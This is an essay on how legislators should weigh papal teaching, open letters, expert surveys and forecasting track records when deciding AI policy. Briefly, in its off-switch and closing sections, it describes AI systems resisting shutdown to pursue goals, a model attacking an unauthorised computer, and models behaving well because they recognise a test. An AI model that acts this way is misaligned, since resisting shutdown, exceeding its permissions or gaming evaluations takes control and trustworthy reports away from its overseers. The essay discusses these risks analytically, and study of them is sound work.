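On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. The meeting's organisers were the Future of Life Institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank. According to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, said that the Vatican's moral leadership could help steer AI onto a better path. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that developers must turn away from superhuman machines "before it is too late".

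In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) offered five considerations, but they did not include a verdict on superintelligence or a call to ban it. He gave reasons for most of them, and people outside his church can assess those reasons.

He said that the future of AI isn't fixed, so people are responsible for guiding its uses, changing them and sometimes refusing them. He argued that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. An atheist can agree with that, or disagree if she thinks only the more powerful system would find a cure in time for her.

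He then said that machines are tools, not persons. He repeated his encyclical's claim that AI systems have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. His office gives a non-Catholic no reason to believe this, and philosophers dispute whether it would be true of every future system. But he added that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". A legislator can investigate that claim by asking whether victims of companies, which are already legal persons, find it harder to hold anyone responsible.

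Leo XIV came closest to a verdict when he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective human oversight. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. Even here he gave a reason, saying that a person whose name goes on a list of suspects or into a border database may be reduced to a piece of data. He also asked for the benefits of AI to reach the people who most need them rather than a privileged few.

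The Pope's last point, which he thought was perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the right principles but lack institutions to apply them, especially international ones. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". If he is right, the senator needs inspectors more than she needs a moral expert. But he seems only partly right, because Aguirre and Andreessen could agree that AI should serve the common good and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence.

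In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes two ways of teaching. Transmission gives the listener second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives her first-hand knowledge. A pope who explains why a faceless entity is bad for victims can teach a non-Catholic by propagation, because once she sees the point she no longer needs to take his word for it.

The Pope can also offer the view of someone outside the industry. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice that people in a quarrel should grab a passing stranger, because their own stake in it stops them from seeing clearly. Chris Olah made a similar point in his talk at the Vatican about the pressures on AI developers. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Olah acknowledged computer scientists can't determine the ethical limits of AI alone. The Vatican doesn't sell AI models. It isn't perfectly neutral,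 but its commitments differ from the companies' and may help it see different mistakes.

For Catholics, a pope's teaching has authority that doesn't depend entirely on his arguments. In August, Leo XIV spoke to a network of Catholic legislators whose annual meeting was about AI and human dignity (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). If the senator were one of them, she could reasonably give his judgement extra weight when deciding what to believe. She would still owe her Muslim, Jewish and atheist constituents a reason for her vote that they could examine without accepting his authority.

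## How far should policymakers defer to AI experts?

A senator who has settled what she thinks is right still has to know how dangerous superintelligence would be. People who study AI know more about that than she does, but they disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, which range from 0 to almost 100 per cent. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed a similar disagreement among highly credentialed analysts about how the cold war was going. This raised the question of what anyone meant by "expert", as Harford recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

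### What goes into a call for a pause

Suppose a group of experts recommends that every company stop training more powerful models for six months. The recommendation is based partly on factual beliefs that further training carries a certain risk and that researchers could repair particular faults in that time. Policymakers have good reason to listen to the experts about those facts. But the experts also have a view about how much risk people should accept, and for whose benefit, and studying AI doesn't make anyone an authority on those questions.

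To see the difference, suppose everyone agrees that the pause would cut the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by 0.3 percentage points. It would then save an expected

0.003 × 8 billion = 24 million lives

Suppose everyone also accepts Carlsmith's generous assumption that safe superintelligence would end all 60 million deaths a year, so a six-month pause would mean 30 million more deaths. An expert who counts only people now alive, and counts them equally, should oppose the pause. Another might support it because she also cares about future generations, or because she thinks exposing people to a new danger is worse than being slow to remove an old one. The two experts agree on all the facts, so a senator who simply follows one of them adopts that expert's moral view along with the estimate.

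Facts and values are harder to separate when an expert calls something "safe". In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because the amount of evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be

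0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, if the model behaves the same way outside the test. That might be good enough for rude answers, but not for cyberattacks by a model that people run a million times a day. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. They would help the senator most by reporting the number of runs and the failure rate they can rule out. Someone with the authority to accept risks on the public's behalf should decide whether that rate is acceptable.

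### The open letters

Experts have usually addressed policymakers through open letters, which tend to combine estimates with value judgements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter, which has 31,810 signatures, called for shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard comes from criminal trials, where societies have decided that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. A footnote cites as a precedent the principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker standard. A system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster might meet that standard if its benefits were large enough.

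The signatories also wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they wanted developers and independent experts, who are also unelected, to write the safety protocols. A few days later the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and warned that its answers didn't necessarily reflect the signatories' views. A senator therefore couldn't learn from either document why 31,810 people favoured a pause.

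Two months later, hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its *Statement on AI Risk* also lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it, as could a company's chief executive and someone who wanted to close the company. Legislators therefore had good reason to look into the danger, but the statement didn't help them decide what to do about it.

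The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while a list on the institute's main site gives 134,015, presumably a later count. The institute's newsletter counted eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. Another signatory was the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add very little to GDP, which suggests that people can sign without agreeing on what the future will look like.

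The experts don't even agree about what they signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures. The same page also quotes the institute's Max Tegmark as saying that "experts want to ban it".

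The first condition builds deference to experts into the policy, because the prohibition could end only when scientists came to believe certain things. Legislators would have to say which scientists count and how many make a consensus. If 90 per cent had to agree, 11 per cent could keep the prohibition in place for ever. The prohibition could also end too easily, since AI companies could get a consensus by hiring most of the relevant scientists. The word "safely" also involves a value judgement, because scientists who all put the risk at 1 per cent could still disagree about whether that is safe. It would be clearer if an elected legislature set the maximum acceptable risk and scientists reported whether the evidence showed that a system was below it.

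The second condition gives the public a say. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Tegmark concluded from this that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race, but nearly a third of respondents had chosen neither of these positions. The institute was also polling on its own proposal, and it gave respondents short descriptions of the technology first.

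The public would partly leave the matter to scientists. When asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, with national governments a close second. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 34 per cent would wait for proof of safety before developing superintelligence and 30 per cent would never develop it. A scientific consensus might win over the first group. No safety test would change the second group's answer, and a legislature would have to decide whether support could be "strong" without them.

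### Goldman's five tests

When experts disagree, a senator who can't judge the science needs some other way to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known answer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two people who both claim expertise:

1. the arguments each one gives, including replies to the other's arguments
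2. how many other experts agree with each
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

Some philosophers doubt that these tests help a novice much, because using them well already takes expertise. That worry is reasonable, and several of the tests are hard to apply to AI. But the senator would still benefit a good deal from learning which opinions deserve less weight than they seem to, even if the tests can't identify the one expert who is right.

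### The off switch

Novices often can't follow an expert's argument, but Goldman suggests that they can still notice when one of two experts has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, though a speaker may sound quick and confident only because she has had practice.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he had emailed. Thirty-five per cent agreed that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. The standard objection is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of systems with different goals to adopt similar subgoals. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most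 heard of it.

The senator can ask an expert who relies on the off switch how he would answer the objection. If he has a good reply, such as that today's models have no lasting goals, she can ask his critics to respond to it. If he has never heard the objection, she should trust him less on this point, though he may still know far more than his critics about how models work.

Field found that experts fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. He suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with safety research rather than opposed to its premises. His results give that only weak support. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. People who already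 worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Field also had each expert read one of four short texts, three of which were warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. A short text can't replace years of study, but it would probably have had a larger effect if ignorance explained most of the disagreement.

The safety researchers, meanwhile, knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, though there were only about ten of them and most came through a fellowship that also funded the study. Each group may therefore have something to learn from the other, and the senator would do well to invite both to the same hearing, where they can respond to each other.

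### What a thousand signatures are worth

Surveys are a better guide to expert agreement than open letters, because people who disagree can also respond. In the largest survey of its kind, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered one version of the question about extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median chance of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. A legislator could honestly quote either number, and might vote differently depending on which one she used.

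The result depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending a talk at Harvard, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5 per cent. The difference probably partly reflects who chooses to attend such an event. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

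The wording of these estimates also matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no date for their estimates, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a lasting loss of power or something else. Two people who say 10 per cent and 30 per cent may be answering different questions. But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, all participants estimated the risk that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Even excluding seven who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

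Agreement among many experts may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman imagines a follower who would believe whatever his leader said, true or false. The follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's word. Most experts aren't like that, but they read the same papers, train under the same people and talk to one another, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

There is a simple formula for the effect. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a risk, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If each error has a variance of *σ*², the variance of their average is

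*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If *m* experts made entirely independent errors, the variance of their average would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the whole group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 experts count as 1,000/100.9, or about ten, independent experts. Another 1,000 people from the same circle would hardly change that number, because it can never rise above 1/*r*, which is ten here. If the second 1,000 instead came from a different field and their errors were uncorrelated with those of the first, the two groups together would count as about twenty. A senator who has heard from many safety researchers would therefore learn more from a few chip engineers or computer security specialists than from many more safety researchers.

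Nobody has measured the correlation for AI experts. If it were 0.01, 1,000 opinions would count as about 91 independent ones, and if it were 0.3, they would count as about three. *r* measures shared errors, not agreement. Experts may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence, which an outsider may find hard to distinguish from a shared mistake.

Signatures are also less informative than estimates because a count of signatures leaves out the people who read the letter and refused to sign. If 1,000 researchers signed, that would be impressive if 1,500 had seen the letter, but much less so if 100,000 had.

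Agreement between the camps deserves more weight than agreement within either of them. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view that safety researchers, academics and people in industry all tended to share. That is decent evidence that the danger deserves attention, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks.

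### Credentials and interests

Policymakers can use credentials to exclude people who know nothing about AI, but not to settle the dispute between its leading scientists. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work, yet Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent and LeCun has put it at zero. A Nobel Prize is an even worse guide, since most of the laureates who signed the statement won theirs for physics, economics or work for peace. And an expert at building AI may not be an expert at making it safe, just as a good programmer may know little about computer security.

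Interests are more revealing. A warning is stronger evidence when the person who gives it would probably have kept quiet if there were no danger. Suppose an employee of a campaign group would warn of a danger with a probability of 90 per cent if it were real, and 60 per cent if it weren't, because her job depends on it. Her warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An engineer with valuable shares might speak up with a probability of only 30 per cent if the danger were real, but 3 per cent if it weren't. His warning multiplies the odds by ten. (His silence would mean much less, since he would probably have kept quiet either way.)

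By this reasoning, warnings from people inside AI companies, such as the employees who signed July's pacing statement, deserve more weight than similar warnings from campaigners. But the insiders' interests are mixed. Axios described a growing consensus that no developer can risk slowing down alone. A slowdown that applied to everyone would leave the companies' relative positions much the same and might save each of them a great deal of money, so supporting one is less of a sacrifice than it seems. Executives may also benefit from describing their products as dangerously powerful.

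Silence can be just as hard to interpret. TIME noted that no Meta employees signed the extinction statement, although the company was near the front of the field. They may have thought the risk was exaggerated, as LeCun did when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. They may also have known that their employer would dislike their signing.

People who campaign for restrictions have interests too. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and paid for a poll in support of the statement. It also donates to the publisher of Transformer, a news site that reported on both the statement and the poll. Transformer rightly told its readers about the donation. An expert who testifies before a legislature should similarly disclose shares, grants, consulting fees and job offers. None of these makes a claim false, but legislators need to know about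 them to judge how much weight to give the testimony.

### Who predicted what

A track record is potentially the best evidence, since events don't care about anyone's reputation. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts, with two from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

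| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2025** | Epoch AI's respondents (median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| **Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, at the end of 2025** | Epoch AI's respondents (median) | 20 points too low | |
| **Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026** | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
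| **Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026** | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| **Year AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem** | More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | 2026 |

The researchers gave that last answer in December 2024, so their median was about 28 years too late. Epoch AI's respondents did well because they were looking only about a year ahead. Some people who expected very fast progress overestimated it. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances rapidly to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that actual progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described, and they later revised that to about 75 per cent.

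One of Field's respondents dismissed a forecast because it extrapolated from a graph, which he thought anyone with a scientific brain would know not to do. Since then, people who extrapolated have mostly done better than people who expected the trend to flatten. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares those who dismissed early language models to people who stayed on the beach after the sea had drawn back before a tsunami. The comparison flatters the author's side, but the record mostly supports that side on the speed of progress.

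It would be a mistake to conclude that company leaders are the best judges of danger. They were close on how fast AI would improve, which they can partly see in unreleased models and partly bring about themselves. A person can be right about how fast a car is going and wrong about whether the brakes work. In fact, no one has a track record on extinction. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a fatal catastrophe this decade at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20. If the decade passes safely, the first gave a probability of 0.99 to what happened, and the second gave 0.80. A senator who had trusted them equally should then think the first is more likely to be right, but only by odds of

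0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24 to 1

She would have moved from 50 per cent confidence in the first expert to about 55.

Other evidence is no more decisive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on the 169 people who took part in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* goes further, arguing that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices and have much the same biases. That is a fair reason to be cautious about long-range forecasts, but a poor reason to ignore an engineer's report of what a model did in a test she observed and recorded.

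The institute now runs a regular panel, which should produce longer records. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included only 63 computer scientists and 97 think-tank researchers, so "experts" in a headline about the panel needn't mean people who build AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panellists again answered a question from the previous summer. Asking the same people again shows who changes their mind when events surprise them.

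Policymakers want to know what would happen if they passed a particular law, and such forecasts are harder to check than forecasts of ordinary events. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would affect the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. If Congress rejects a pause on AI development, no one will learn whether a forecast of the pause's effects was right. So even an AI system with an excellent record on elections would give a senator only limited help in deciding how to vote.

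### When to defer, when to ask and when to act

A sensible non-expert avoids both gullibility and conceit. A senator would be gullible to vote for whatever the last witness recommended, and conceited to think, after reading two articles, that she understands the models better than the people who train them.

A policymaker should usually defer to experts on narrow factual questions that others have been able to check. If three teams with different employers examine a model's records and agree that it attacked a computer nobody had told it to attack, she has no good reason to insist on her own theory. Accepting their finding is different from taking a moral verdict on trust, because independent teams can repeat a test, and some of them would gain from showing that the others were wrong.

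A policymaker should ask for reasons when an expert goes from a finding to a policy. In a letter urging companies to agree on a pacing framework, state legislators call coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). That is a much stronger claim than the companies' employees made in July, when they asked for the tools to slow down. To support it, the legislators would need to explain why strict liability, a prohibition or faster safety research couldn't work. They may well be able to, but an expert's warning about the danger doesn't explain why those alternatives would fail.

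Mark Beall, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, says that when AI researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen". He is right, but listening to experts doesn't always mean doing what they recommend. A prudent senator would ask each witness for the estimated risk, the evidence for it, how much the proposed law would reduce it, and how much risk the witness thinks people should accept. She can then accept the first three answers and still disagree with the witness about how much risk is acceptable.

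A policymaker shouldn't wait for the experts to agree before she decides, because she can use their differing estimates to judge the risk. If she has equal confidence in an expert who says 1 per cent and one who says 20, she should act as if the risk were 10.5 per cent. That is well above the 3 per cent at which the two-year delay became worthwhile in the example of the two ministers, so her uncertainty about who is right doesn't justify acting on the lower estimate.

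A single extreme estimate can distort an average, though. If nine experts say 1 per cent and a tenth says 99, the average is 10.8 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the tenth. An expert who wanted to influence policy could do so by exaggerating. The senator needs Goldman's tests to decide whether the tenth expert has noticed something or merely has a strong opinion. She should also check whether leaving him out would change her vote. If it would, she should learn much more about his reasons before relying on them.

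She can also narrow the disagreement. The two camps in Field's survey disagree about whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, which researchers can partly test. A legislature could ask each camp to say in advance which results would change its mind, and have independent testers try to shut down each new model while it was working on a task. The camps would have to agree on how to tell whether a model was behaving well because it had recognised the test. The law could then require training to stop if a model resisted. Someone who is sure that models will always obey should have little objection, since he would expect companies to pay only for the tests.
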